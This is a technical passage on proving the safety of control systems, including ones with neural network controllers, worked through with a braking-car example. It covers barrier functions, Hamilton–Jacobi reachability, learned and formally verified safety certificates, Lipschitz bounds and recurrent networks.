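A finite-horizon enclosure that covers ten seconds does not show that the system is safe after that. A longer horizon needs more steps, and no finite number of steps covers unlimited time unless the analyst can show that the system has stopped reaching new states. The usual way to avoid a horizon is to find a robustly invariant set, which the system cannot leave under any allowed disturbance. Checking the boundary of the set once is then enough for all time.

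### Sets that no disturbance can push the system out of

If a robustly invariant set contains all the starting states and no unsafe ones, the system is safe forever. When the system only flows, the analyst needs to check just the boundary. At every point there, the velocity must point inward or along the boundary under every allowed disturbance.

Take the system ẋ = −x + w again, with w at most 0.1 in size, and the interval from −r to r. At the right end the velocity is at most −r + 0.1, which is zero or negative exactly when r is at least 0.1. By symmetry, the same condition keeps the state from leaving at the left end. If r is 0.06, a constant push of 0.1 gives a velocity of 0.04 at the right end and moves the state out. Suppose the system starts within 0.05 of zero and the bad states are those at least 0.2 from zero. Then the interval proves safety for any r from 0.1 up to but not including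 0.2.

The boundary check also needs a Lipschitz condition on the velocity. The earlier system ẋ = 2√|x| has zero velocity at 0, so the set of all x ≤ 0 passes the check. But the solution x = t² starts at 0 and leaves the set.

Suppose a car brakes at 5 m/s² and a disturbance, such as a downhill slope, can reduce this by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case, the car slows at 4 m/s² and needs v²/8 metres to stop from speed v. At 20 m/s this is 50 m, compared with 40 m without the disturbance.

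Let d be the distance to an obstacle and v the car's speed, so that the bad states are those with d < 0. While the car brakes, the set of states with d ≥ v²/8 is robustly invariant. When the car slows by a small amount s, the required distance v²/8 falls by about sv/4. Under the worst disturbance, this takes s/4 seconds, in which the car travels about sv/4 metres, so a state on the edge of the set stays on the edge. Under any weaker disturbance, the car travels less far and the state moves inward. Once the car stops, its brakes hold it there.

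The set d ≥ v²/10 is invariant only when there is no disturbance. If the full disturbance acts, a car that starts braking at 20 m/s with 40 m left hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

Ratschan (2017), in *Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates*, notes that every robustly safe system has a robustly invariant set that proves its safety. If the system is still safe when its velocity can deviate by up to ε, the states it can reach under that deviation form such a set. But finding them means computing reachable states over unlimited time, which was the original problem. Ratschan therefore also proves that, when the safe states form a bounded region, the states reachable within some finite time under deviation ε, followed by a short extra period under deviation ε/2, form a set that the system cannot leave under deviation ε/2. Analysis over a long enough finite time can therefore prove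 safety for unlimited time, although the theorem does not give the required length.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function describes an invariant set by a formula, so that an analyst can check the set without computing any trajectories. Prajna and Jadbabaie introduced the idea in 2004. In Ratschan's restatement, a differentiable function h must meet three conditions:

- h is zero or positive at every starting state,
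- h is increasing, at a rate strictly above zero, at every state where it equals zero,
- no state where h is positive is bad.

A trajectory that starts where h ≥ 0 can never cross to h < 0, because it would have to pass through h = 0 while h was falling.

For the car, the natural choice is the distance left minus the distance needed in the worst case,

h = d − v²/8.

Under full braking with disturbance w, the distance changes at the rate −v and the speed at the rate −5 + w. The chain rule then gives

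ḣ = −v − (v/4)(−5 + w) = v(1 − w)/4.

This is never negative when w is at most 1. At 20 m/s, h grows by 5 m per second without a disturbance and stays constant under the worst one. The same calculation for d − v²/10 gives −vw/5, so any disturbance reduces that function.

The car's function meets only a weak form of the second condition, because the rate of change of h can be exactly zero. This still guarantees safety here, since h never decreases anywhere while the car brakes. In general, a weak inequality that holds only on the edge does not guarantee safety. For example, if ẋ = 1 and h = −x³, then h has zero rate of change at x = 0, but the state passes through 0 and h becomes negative.

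In a hybrid system, jumps must also not take h from nonnegative to negative. If h is continuous, a barrier proof then covers Zeno behaviour too. The set where h ≥ 0 is closed, so it contains the whole safe reachable set, including any states the system enters after infinitely many jumps. The false certificate for the bouncing ball relied on the condition E > 0, which does not define a closed set.

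A car does not have to brake fully all the time. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, use a condition that lets h fall while it is large:

ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. If some control value always meets this condition, h is a *control* barrier function. With α(h) = 0.5h, for example, h can at most halve about every 1.4 seconds, so it never becomes negative.

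In the car example, the controller can choose any braking rate a from 0 to 5, and we assume w = 1. The condition then becomes a ≥ 5 − 2h/v. At 20 m/s, it requires the following braking rates.

| Distance to the obstacle (m) | h (m) | Least braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 80 | 30 | 2 |
| 60 | 10 | 4 |
| 50 | 0 | 5 |

A computer can use this rule to filter the driver's commands. If a command brakes hard enough, the computer passes it on. Otherwise, the computer raises the braking to the required level.

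### Known and unknown bounds

The car's barrier function depends on the disturbance bound, because the 8 in v²/8 is twice the worst-case deceleration. If the bound is unknown, an analyst can require the strict inequality on the edge for the undisturbed dynamics alone. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour (2022), in *A Converse Robust-Safety Theorem for Differential Inclusions*, describe conditions under which this is enough for robust safety. The system then tolerates some positive deviation at every state, but the amount can vary from state to state, and the inequality alone does not give its size.

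Kolathaya and Ames report that in practice, even with control barrier functions, small sensing errors made cars cross the edges of narrow lanes and delays made flying robots collide. Engineers usually add a buffer, but Kolathaya and Ames knew of no method for estimating how large it should be.

Their answer is *input-to-state safety*, the counterpart for safety of input-to-state stability. A set h ≥ 0 is input-to-state safe if, for every disturbance up to some limit, the larger set

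h ≥ −γ(‖w‖)

is invariant, where ‖w‖ is the greatest size of the disturbance and γ is an increasing function with γ(0) = 0. For ẋ = −x + w, suppose an engineer designed for disturbances of up to 0.1 and chose the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. If the disturbance reaches 0.15 instead, the interval from −0.15 to 0.15 is invariant, so the safe set has to grow by 0.05 on each side.

Such a bound does not always exist. In Kolathaya and Ames's example, the system is ẋ = −x + x²u and the state must stay at or below 2. Without control or a disturbance, x shrinks from 2 towards zero, so the system is safe. But if a disturbance of 1 enters through u, the state grows from 2 and becomes infinite after 0.69 units of time. The controller u = −x² prevents this by acting most strongly where a disturbance has the most effect. Kolathaya and Ames prove that, with this controller, the state stays at or below 2 +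 w²/4 under a disturbance of size w.

This bound is safe but loose. The state passes 2 only when the disturbance exceeds 4.5. Under a constant disturbance of 6, the state settles at about 2.36, while the bound allows 11.

If the disturbance reduces the braking car's deceleration by 1.5 m/s² instead of 1, the car slows at 3.5 m/s² and needs 57.1 m to stop from 20 m/s. A driver who brakes at 50 m therefore needs a buffer of 7.1 m, and at 30 m/s the buffer would have to be 16.1 m. But no set of the form h ≥ −γ is invariant under this disturbance, because h keeps falling as long as the car moves. Input-to-state safety requires the controller to hold the state at the edge of the larger set, and the car cannot do this because its brakes are already fully on.

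### Does every safe system have a barrier function?

A safe system may have no barrier function that satisfies the strict inequality. For example, a system with ẋ = 0 that starts at 0 never moves, so it is safe if the bad states are those with x ≥ 1. Any suitable h must equal zero somewhere between 0 and 1, and the strict inequality requires h to increase there, but h stays constant because x does.

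An arbitrarily small perturbation can make this system drift to 1, so it is not robustly safe. Ratschan proves that every robustly safe differential equation with a smooth right-hand side has a barrier function, provided that the safe states form a bounded region and the closures of the starting set and the bad set do not meet. Earlier theorems needed extra technical conditions or covered only a special class of systems.

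To construct the function, the proof starts with the set V of all states that the system can reach under the tolerated deviation. If a state's exact trajectory crosses the boundary of V, the proof assigns that state the time since the trajectory entered V or, if it has not yet entered, the time remaining as a negative number. This value increases by one per unit of time along the trajectory.

For example, suppose the system ẋ = −x starts at 0.5 and can deviate by up to 0.1. The upper edge of V is 0.5. A state at 1 takes 0.69 units of time to fall to 0.5, so its value is −0.69. Robustness ensures that no exact trajectory crosses the boundary twice. If one did, a small deviation could take the system from inside V to outside it, which is impossible because V already contains every state that such deviations can reach. The last step smooths the function so that it has a derivative everywhere.

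*Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (2020) obtains a barrier function that is also a Lyapunov function for a set. Maghenem and Ghanbarpour remove the requirement that the safe region be bounded and allow a range of velocities at each state, as long as the range varies continuously. They also apply their theorem to digital control. A controller that holds its output between readings, with some minimum time between them, can be safe if a continuously updated controller is robustly safe, the safe region is bounded, and trajectories cannot blow up between readings.

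These theorems don't cover the braking car, because they allow every velocity to deviate, including that of a stopped car, which could then creep forward until it reached the obstacle. The car is still safe against every disturbance to its braking, and d − v²/8 proves this with the weak inequality. An engineer who expects the car to creep would have to add creeping to the model.

Even where the theorems apply, they show only that a barrier function exists. Finding one by hand was easy for the car because its stopping distance has a simple formula, but most systems have no such formula.

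### A game between the controller and the disturbance

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* computes the safe set, so no one has to guess it. It treats safety as a game in which the controller steers the system away from the bad set and the disturbance pushes the system toward it. *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) proved that the solution of one partial differential equation describes the game's outcome exactly.

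The analyst first chooses a function g that is positive outside the bad set and zero or negative inside it. For the car, g can be the distance d. The value V(τ, x) is the smallest g that occurs within time τ from state x, when the controller maximises this margin and the disturbance minimises it. It satisfies

∂V/∂τ = min{0, H}, with V(0, x) = g(x) and

H = max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

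Here f gives the velocity for control u and disturbance w, and H is the fastest rate at which the controller can make V grow against the worst disturbance. The minimum with zero ensures that V never rises as the horizon gets longer. Without it, a system that entered the bad set and then left it would count as safe. V can have kinks where ∇V does not exist, so the theorem uses a generalised solution, the *viscosity solution*.

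From any state with V ≤ 0, the disturbance can force the system into the bad set within time τ, whatever the controller does. From every other state, the controller can keep the system out by choosing the u that attains the maximum in H.

For the car, the best control is full braking and the worst disturbance is always 1. The solution is

- V = d − vτ + 2τ² while the car is still moving, when τ < v/4,
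- V = d − v²/8 once it has had time to stop.

In the first case, ∂V/∂τ and H both equal −v + 4τ, which is negative. In the second, both are zero. The long-horizon value is therefore the earlier barrier function. At 20 m/s, the distance that counts as safe depends on the horizon as follows.

| Horizon (s) | Distance needed at 20 m/s (m) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 3 | 42 |
| 4 | 48 |
| 5 or more | 50 |

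An analyst who stopped at two seconds would accept a distance of 35 m, from which the car hits the obstacle a moment later. After five seconds V no longer changes, so the answer holds for unlimited time. (A car that needs exactly the available distance now counts as unsafe, because the method uses a closed bad set.)

In other systems, V may converge only as the horizon grows. *GUARDIAN* (2026) uses this limit to define the *maximal safe set* for systems that move in steps. From any state in this set, some control can keep the system safe forever despite the disturbance. A guessed barrier function may describe only part of the set.

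### Who moves first?

In H, the controller's maximum is outside the disturbance's minimum, so the disturbance responds to the control value chosen at that instant. The order matters when, for example, the velocity is u·w and each side must choose 1 or −1, because whoever chooses second determines the direction.

Mitchell and colleagues let the disturbance respond to the controller's present choice but not to its future ones. In practice, controllers usually see only the state, and an opponent might too, but that version of the game is harder to turn into an equation. Giving the disturbance this advantage can only enlarge the computed unsafe set, so any error is on the safe side. According to the CMU Intent Lab, the advantage is small. The disturbance has no advantage in the car example, because the velocity is the sum of one term that depends on the braking and one that depends on the disturbance.

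The disturbance can also change at every moment. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this assumption may be too pessimistic for a quantity that is unknown but constant, such as a vehicle's mass.

The roles of the controller and the disturbance depend on the question. If the system should reach the target, the controller minimises the distance to it and the disturbance maximises that distance (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*).

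### The cost of a grid

The standard method stores V at the points of a grid over the state space and updates every point for each small step in τ. The number of points grows as quickly as the number of cells in the cell method. With 100 points per dimension, a system with six variables needs 10¹² points, or 8 terabytes at eight bytes per number. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues found that systems with up to three dimensions were quick to analyse and that those with four or five were slow but feasible.

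A grid solution is also not an enclosure. Mitchell and colleagues designed their program to be as accurate as possible, and its error "may be of either sign", so it can classify an unsafe state as safe. They tested it on a game in which one aircraft tries to come too close to another, because this game has an exact solution. The largest error was about the width of one grid cell, and the average was below 3% of that. In about 1,600 further examples from air traffic over northern California and Nevada, the method found every potential conflict and gave three false alarms. This is good evidence of accuracy, but a proof would still need a bound on the grid error. Mitchell and colleagues note that viability theory, a related approach, has numerical schemes that guarantee the direction of the error.

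Some systems split into smaller ones. A system of six variables that splits into two independent groups of three needs two million points instead of 10¹². Bansal and colleagues describe a method that is exact for some systems even when the parts share variables or controls, and report results for quadcopter models with six and ten dimensions. If a system does not split exactly, an analyst can treat a variable from one part as a disturbance in another, which is safe but makes the unsafe set larger.

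### Learned solutions

DeepReach, a method from 2021, replaces the grid with a neural network, which avoids storing a value for every grid point. The network is trained to satisfy the equation at randomly chosen states and times. It does so only approximately, so it could overestimate or underestimate safety.

Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, point out that DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally, so V may be too high as easily as too low. They train for a *subsolution* instead, a function that satisfies

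V ≤ g and ∂V/∂τ ≤ H

at every state and time. A subsolution never exceeds the true value, so its unsafe set contains the true one. For the car, d − v²/7 is a subsolution, although it demands 57 m at 20 m/s instead of 50. The function d − v²/10 is not, because H is −v/5 while ∂V/∂τ is zero. A subsolution that does not depend on τ works as a barrier function with the weak inequality.

To leave room for training errors, ConDR trains the network to satisfy ∂V/∂τ ≤ H − ε. If the network satisfies this everywhere, the result still holds when the model's H is wrong by up to ε. In six-dimensional tests with two aircraft, DeepReach classified 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe, and ConDR 0.06%. The next table gives the share of simulated runs that ended in a collision when each network was used as a safety filter.

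| System | Dimensions | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative position | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Two aircraft, separate positions | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| Quadcopter | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

Some of these runs may have started where no controller could prevent a collision. But with ConDR's filter, the aircraft in the six-dimensional model collided in 7.8% of runs against a learned opponent, even from starting states that Givens and colleagues had verified as safe. A learned value function can therefore reduce collisions in systems with too many dimensions for a grid, but it does not prove safety.

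One way to prove safety is to bound the worst violation. If V ≤ g and ∂V/∂τ exceeds H by at most δ everywhere, then every state with V > δT is safe for a horizon T. For the faulty function d − v²/10, the violation is at most 4 at speeds up to 20 m/s. Over a five-second horizon the correction is 20 m, so a car at 20 m/s needs more than 60 m. This bound is valid, but it is 10 m longer than the true distance.

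It is hard to show that a given δ holds everywhere. Givens and colleagues checked 200,000 random points for each network and obtained a δ that holds, with 99.9% confidence, on 99% of the states and times from which they sampled. The remaining 1% may contain much larger violations, and the worst disturbance could steer the system there. Givens and colleagues therefore do not present the result as a formal certificate.

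A formal verifier can check every state instead. This matters because a network's errors may admit unsafe states to the supposedly safe set (*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, 2025). For a controller with a fixed policy, it is enough to prove that every state the network accepts satisfies the safety constraint and that its successor is also accepted. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that proves such conditions, written as inequalities, by computing bounds over boxes of states and splitting any box whose bound is too loose.

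Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) alternate between training and verification in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*. Their program looks for whole regions where the network breaks one of the two conditions, retrains the network on states from those regions, and calls the verifier when it finds no more. The table compares this method with an earlier one that looks for individual failures. "Share certified" is the share of states that the verified set contains, out of those from which the fixed policy stayed safe for 100 steps.

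| System | Dimensions | Share certified, earlier method | Time (s) | Share certified, new method | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 97% | 219 | 97% | 108 |
| Unicycle avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 94% | 5,793 | 95% | 1,287 |
| Small racing car | 4 | – | over 9,000 | 62% | 1,729 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 46% | 8,326 | 45% | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49% | 7,955 | 70% | 1,732 |

The network for the robot arm has only about 1,300 parameters, compared with 10¹² points for a grid. But the largest system here has six dimensions, while the unverified networks handle 13. In three of the five cases, the proof also leaves out 30% or more of the states that the policy keeps safe.

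The proof also concerns a learned discrete-time model of the system. The model has no disturbance, so the proof shows invariance but not robust invariance. Clement and colleagues suggest verifying the second condition with a margin to allow for the model's errors, but they did not do this.

They then used the certificate as a filter for the small racing car. In five simulated runs with a steering delay and other disturbances, the filtered car never collided, while the ordinary controller collided in all five and the backup policy alone in four. A physical car also avoided six obstacles on a new track. In the simulations, the filter braked whenever the car was about to leave the certified set. The verified model does not include braking, so braking may account for part of the filter's success.

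## Do these notions of robustness carry over to neural networks?

The previous section used learned certificates to check a given controller, but the controller can also be a neural network. The definitions of safe reachability, robust analysis and robust invariance still apply, because they refer only to states and transitions, not to the controller's design. Whether a closed loop satisfies them depends mainly on how the network's output becomes an action and on how long the loop runs.

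### Networks with continuous outputs

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, adds a fixed vector and applies an activation function to every entry. A common activation function is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For example, a network with two hidden neurons can compute

u = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1,

which equals x between −1 and 1 and stays at −1 or 1 outside that range.

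All these operations are continuous, so the network is a continuous map. If the plant's next state also depends continuously on its present state and on u, one step of the closed loop is continuous, and so is any fixed number of steps N. So on a closed and bounded set of states, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that any two trajectories starting within δ of each other stay within ε of each other for all N steps. Enlarging the starting set by δ therefore enlarges the set of states reachable in N steps by at most ε, so the analysis is robust.

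This guarantee can fail over unlimited time, as it did for the growing quantity ẋ = x. If the plant follows x := x + 0.1u, the loop computes x := 1.1x near 0, so a small enough error grows by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, about 117, in 50 steps.

### Choosing the highest-scoring action

Many neural network controllers choose from a short list of actions by giving each action a score and taking the one with the highest. The scores are continuous, but the choice jumps when one score overtakes another.

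Suppose the score for "go to 1" is x, the score for "go to −1" is −x, and ties go to the first action, so the policy is "go to 1 if x is at least 0, otherwise to −1". The reachable set from {0} is {0, 1}. The system can also reach −1 from the interval [−δ, δ] for every δ > 0, so the best robust approximation gives {−1, 0, 1}. If −1 is a bad state, the exact analysis classifies 0 as a safe start, although an error of one billionth can send the system to −1 in one step.

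*Hysteresis-Based RL* (De Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw, 2022) reports this problem in policies trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller to earn more reward. In its example, a vehicle moves forward at constant speed and must steer around an obstacle. The trained policy steers left if the vehicle's sideways position y is positive and right if y is negative. With measurement errors of size 0.1, vehicles starting at y = 0.15 and y = −0.15 pass the obstacle, but one starting at y = 0 crashes into it.

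The vehicle crashes because the measurement error recurs. It starts to turn left, measures its position as on the right, turns right, and so on, so it drives almost straight ahead. Arbitrarily small errors can have this effect. An error in the starting position alone would not cause this crash, since it would send the vehicle to one side or the other, and both sides are safe.

De Priester and colleagues add hysteresis, like the thermostat's. They train two policies on overlapping regions, and the controller keeps using one until the vehicle leaves that policy's region. Suppose the controller switches to "right" only when the measured y is below −0.2, and back to "left" only when it is above 0.2. A measurement error of 0.1 then cannot make it alternate, because the vehicle would have to move from a true y below −0.1 to one above 0.1 before the controller could switch back. The choice is still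 discontinuous, but when the decision is close, either choice is now safe.

A continuous range of actions does not remove the difficulty. In another of their examples, a point on a circle must move to a target. The trained policy turns it clockwise on the upper half and anticlockwise on the lower half. With errors of size 0.1, a point that starts directly opposite the target is still near its start after four seconds. If the policy's average action varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere between the clockwise and anticlockwise regions, and the point can get stuck there.

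### Robust approximations of classifiers and regressors

Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, apply the closed-set framework of Moggi and colleagues to a single pass through a network. They treat the network as a map from closed sets of inputs to closed sets of outputs, and limit each input to a bounded range.

A *classifier* returns one of finitely many classes, such as "left" or "right". Zhou and colleagues point out that a classifier can be continuous only if it always returns the same class, because its inputs form one connected region and its outputs are isolated points. They also prove two results about robust approximations:

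- Every classifier has a tightest robust approximation.
- Unless the classifier is constant, every robust approximation returns several classes for at least one exactly known input.

The tightest approximation returns several classes only on the boundaries between classes, which usually have zero volume. Zhou and colleagues left open whether a program can compute this approximation in general. In practice, an analyst uses a coarser one that returns several classes in a band around each boundary. When the classes are a controller's actions, the analyst follows every action that the approximation returns.

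Moggi and colleagues proved that composing the best robust approximations of two maps gives a robust enclosure of the combined map, but not always the best one. For example, suppose a first step replaces x by |x| and the policy above then chooses where to go. Every start leads to 1, so the combined map is robust. But the first step leaves 0 at 0, where the policy's best robust approximation returns both −1 and 1. The composed approximation therefore includes −1, which the system never reaches, even with a small error in the starting point.

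A *regressor* returns a number, such as a braking force. Since it is continuous, exact analysis of one pass is already robust. Zhou and colleagues show that suitable interval arithmetic is robust too, although it may be less precise. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always returns 0, but for inputs in [−0.1, 0.1], interval arithmetic returns [0, 0.1] − [0, 0.1] = [−0.1, 0.1] because it treats the two terms as unrelated. The extra width disappears as the input interval shrinks to a point.

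### How sensitive is one decision?

Robustness guarantees that some input error is harmless, and we can use a Lipschitz constant to calculate how large that error can be. For example, suppose the winning class leads every other class by at least 0.5, and no lead changes by more than 10 times the change in the input. Then no input error below 0.05 can change the decision.

For a ReLU network, the Lipschitz constant on a box of inputs is the greatest size of its gradient there. ReLU has no derivative at 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the Clarke gradient, which at such a point contains both slopes and everything between them. Their algorithm, lipDT, works as follows:

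1. Enclose the gradient on each box with interval arithmetic, which gives a lower and an upper bound on its size.
2. Take the largest upper bound as an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the largest lower bound as a lower bound.
3. Discard every box whose upper bound is below this lower bound.
4. Halve the remaining boxes along every input and repeat.

The bounds are valid whenever the user stops the program, and outward rounding keeps them valid despite rounding error. Zhou and colleagues also proved the method complete for differentiable networks and almost all ReLU networks, meaning the two bounds get as close together as the user wants. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is an exception. Its Lipschitz constant is 0, but at x = 0 the interval method encloses the slope in [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. The upper bound therefore stays at 1 however often the program halves the boxes.

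The experiments compare lipDT with other tools on two small networks. For the network with two inputs, Zhou and colleagues deliberately chose a tiny region where two kinks meet.

| Tool | What has a guarantee | Error, two inputs | Error, 784 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| lipDT | Method and implementation | None | None |
| lipMIP, ZLip, FastLip | Method only | 87% too low | Under 0.00001% too low |
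| CLEVER | Neither | 13% too low | Under 0.0001% too high |
| SeqLip | Neither | 34% too low | 93% too high |

Underestimating the constant is the dangerous error, because it makes a decision look more robust than it is. Rounding errors caused the 87% error even though the three methods are correct in theory. Statistical estimates can also fail on ordinary regions. At one stage of training a single-input network, CLEVER estimated a constant of about 127 when the true value was 2.4.

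lipDT is limited mainly by the number of inputs. Halving a box along each of n inputs creates 2ⁿ smaller boxes, so Zhou and colleagues consider about ten inputs the practical maximum. For a drone with twelve state variables, each split would create 4,096 boxes. The handwritten-digit network, with 784 inputs, was feasible only because the first bounds already agreed.

### Later work on cost and rounding

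A much faster exact method for networks with many inputs is unlikely. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that even approximating within any fixed factor the Lipschitz constant of a three-layer ReLU network takes time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logical puzzles. According to *Parameterized Complexity of L_p-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026), the problem is easier for ReLU networks whose output is a convex function of the input. The exact constant for these networks can be computed in polynomial time if input error is measured as the sum of the absolute changes in all inputs.

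Having few inputs is not enough if the network is deep. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that the problem stays hard even with a single input. The proof uses functions such as

g(x) = ReLU(2x) − 2 ReLU(2x − 1),

which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying g 30 times takes only 60 neurons but gives a zigzag with more than a billion straight pieces. Zhou and colleagues found that lipDT's running time grew almost linearly with depth, but they tested random networks with at most ten hidden layers.

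Newer tools offer different compromises. *ExLipBaB* (2026) computes exact constants for piecewise-linear networks and still gives upper and lower bounds if stopped early. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) handles larger networks by bounding them in stages, and its fastest versions are almost instantaneous because they use an explicit formula at each stage.

Rounding inside the network is a separate problem. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, points out that a network running on a real computer has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. For ordinary trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for input errors of about two millionths or less, but someone who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last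 hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect at the output. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and the classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. A certifier that assumed exact arithmetic still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but a search found that at least 24 of these certificates were false.

Murray's solution keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate bound on the rounding error. The leading class's margin must then be larger than the combined effect of the input perturbation and the rounding error. The check takes milliseconds per input.

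### From one decision to a whole run

In a closed loop, each decision affects the next input, so an analyst needs to know how one whole step of plant and controller changes an error. The two-neuron network from the start of this section has a Lipschitz constant of 1. With this network, each step multiplies errors near 0 by 1.1 if the plant is x := x + 0.1u, and by 0.9 if it is x := x − 0.1u. In the second case, even if a new error of up to 0.01 enters at every step, the total error stays below 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1.

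No measurement of the network alone can distinguish these two loops. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the parts doesn't either, because they ignore the sign of a slope, so the sum is 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1 in both cases. Enclosing the slope of the whole step gives 1.1 for one loop and 0.9 for the other.

Low sensitivity of the controller is therefore not sufficient for a safe loop. A controller that always returns 0 has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but with the plant x := 1.1x, errors still grow 117-fold in 50 steps. Low sensitivity is also not necessary. With the plant x := 5x + u and the controller u = −4.5x, the controller multiplies every measurement error by 4.5, but the loop halves the state at each step. If measurement errors are at most 0.01, a state that starts at 0 stays within 0.045/(1 − 0.5) = 0.09 of 0.

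A loop can even keep magnifying small errors and still be safe. Suppose the loop repeats x := g(x), where g is the zigzag function above. A small error typically doubles at each step, so an error of one millionth makes the state unpredictable after about 20 steps. But a state that starts between 0 and 1 never leaves that interval, so the loop is safe if all bad states lie outside it.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how errors grow in seven simulated control tasks. They trained controllers with the algorithms SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, and estimated the *maximal Lyapunov exponent* λ of each closed loop. A tiny difference between two states changes on average like e^(λt) over t steps, so λ is about 0.095 if the difference grows by 10% per step and about −0.105 if it shrinks by 10%.

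With no control, λ was 0 in every task. SAC and TD3 made it negative in the three simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. In the four tasks with a walking or running robot, all three algorithms made it positive, although the controllers earned high average rewards. When Young and Pugeault changed a walking robot's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees, its motion diverged after about 50 steps and its total reward changed considerably. They reduced this effect in Dreamer V3 by penalising divergence during training.

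These exponents are estimates from 20 starting states per controller, and they do not show whether a robot would enter a particular bad state. But a positive λ limits what an analysis can achieve over a long horizon, even when each decision is insensitive to perturbation, as with the growing quantity.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates a memory, or hidden state, with each new input, so it is a dynamical system even without a plant. For a fixed number of inputs, an analyst can unroll it into a feedforward network that contains one copy of the recurrent network per input. The unrolled network is continuous if the activations are. But the input may have no fixed length. Zhou and colleagues left recurrent networks to future work.

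*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies inputs of unlimited length. Its method keeps a box around the hidden state and updates it with interval arithmetic, so each new input takes the same amount of computation. Whether the box stays useful depends on how the network updates its memory.

In models such as Mamba, each memory entry follows h := ah + u, where a is at least 0 and below 1. If a is 0.9 and u ranges from −0.01 to 0.01, the box for h grows towards the interval from −0.1 to 0.1 and never beyond it. That interval is robustly invariant, so it bounds h for inputs of any length. In general a and u depend on the input, but once the program has enclosed them, repeating the update loses no further precision.

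Other models rotate their hidden state, which causes the wrapping effect. In one example, each step turns the hidden state by 45 degrees and shrinks it by 15%. If each input can deviate by up to ε, the true hidden state stays within 4.7ε of zero, but the box used to bound it grows by about 20% per step. After 50 steps, the box's half-width is more than 22,000ε. Bounding the hidden state with discs avoids this growth because rotation doesn't change a disc's shape.

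The third group contains LSTM and GRU networks, which use the hidden state itself to decide what to keep in memory. Xie and Alanwar construct a small LSTM that forgets errors quickly, so its true reachable set is only a fixed multiple of ε wide. The box computed by box analysis is a single point when ε = 0, but for every positive ε it eventually grows to at least 0.94 wide. Over any fixed number of steps, the box still shrinks to a point as ε goes to 0. The lack of robustness comes entirely from the box analysis, because the exact reachable set changes only slightly when ε does.

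Xie and Alanwar also trained small text classifiers to have useful guarantees when a perturbed passage appears any number of times before the document. On one task, minGRU models kept nearly as many guarantees as they had without the extra text, and their accuracy stayed above 80% in every run. Mamba's accuracy fell below 78% in two of three runs. Guarantees covering any text made from a given set of words were informative mainly when the set contained a single word.

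These experiments do not include a control loop, in which the network's output would affect its later inputs. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, study such a loop, with one recurrent ReLU network as the controller and another as a model of the plant. They compute the exact reachable set after a fixed number of steps, and the set of initial states that lead to a given target. They represent these sets as *hybrid zonotopes*, which are constrained zonotopes in which some factors can only be −1 or 1. These two-valued factors encode whether the input to each ReLU is positive or negative. Their number grows with the size of the network and the number of steps, so the user can cap it and accept an enclosure instead of the exact set. The result applies to the learned model of the plant, which has no disturbance term, so the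 real plant could still leave the computed set.

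## How is a control loop with a neural network verified, and how well does it work?

A network controller usually reads the state at fixed times, for example every 0.1 seconds, and holds its output until the next reading. To verify the closed loop over a finite horizon, a program repeats three steps for every reading:

1. Enclose all states that are possible at the time of the reading.
2. Enclose all outputs that the network can give for those states.
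3. Enclose all states that the plant can enter before the next reading, and check them against the bad set.

Set propagation handles the third step, and several methods can bound a network's output for the second. The difficulty lies in joining them.

### Why the output must stay tied to the state

Suppose the plant's next state is x + u and the network computes u = −0.5x. The next state is then 0.5x, so the loop halves the state at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies within about 0.03 of zero after five steps.

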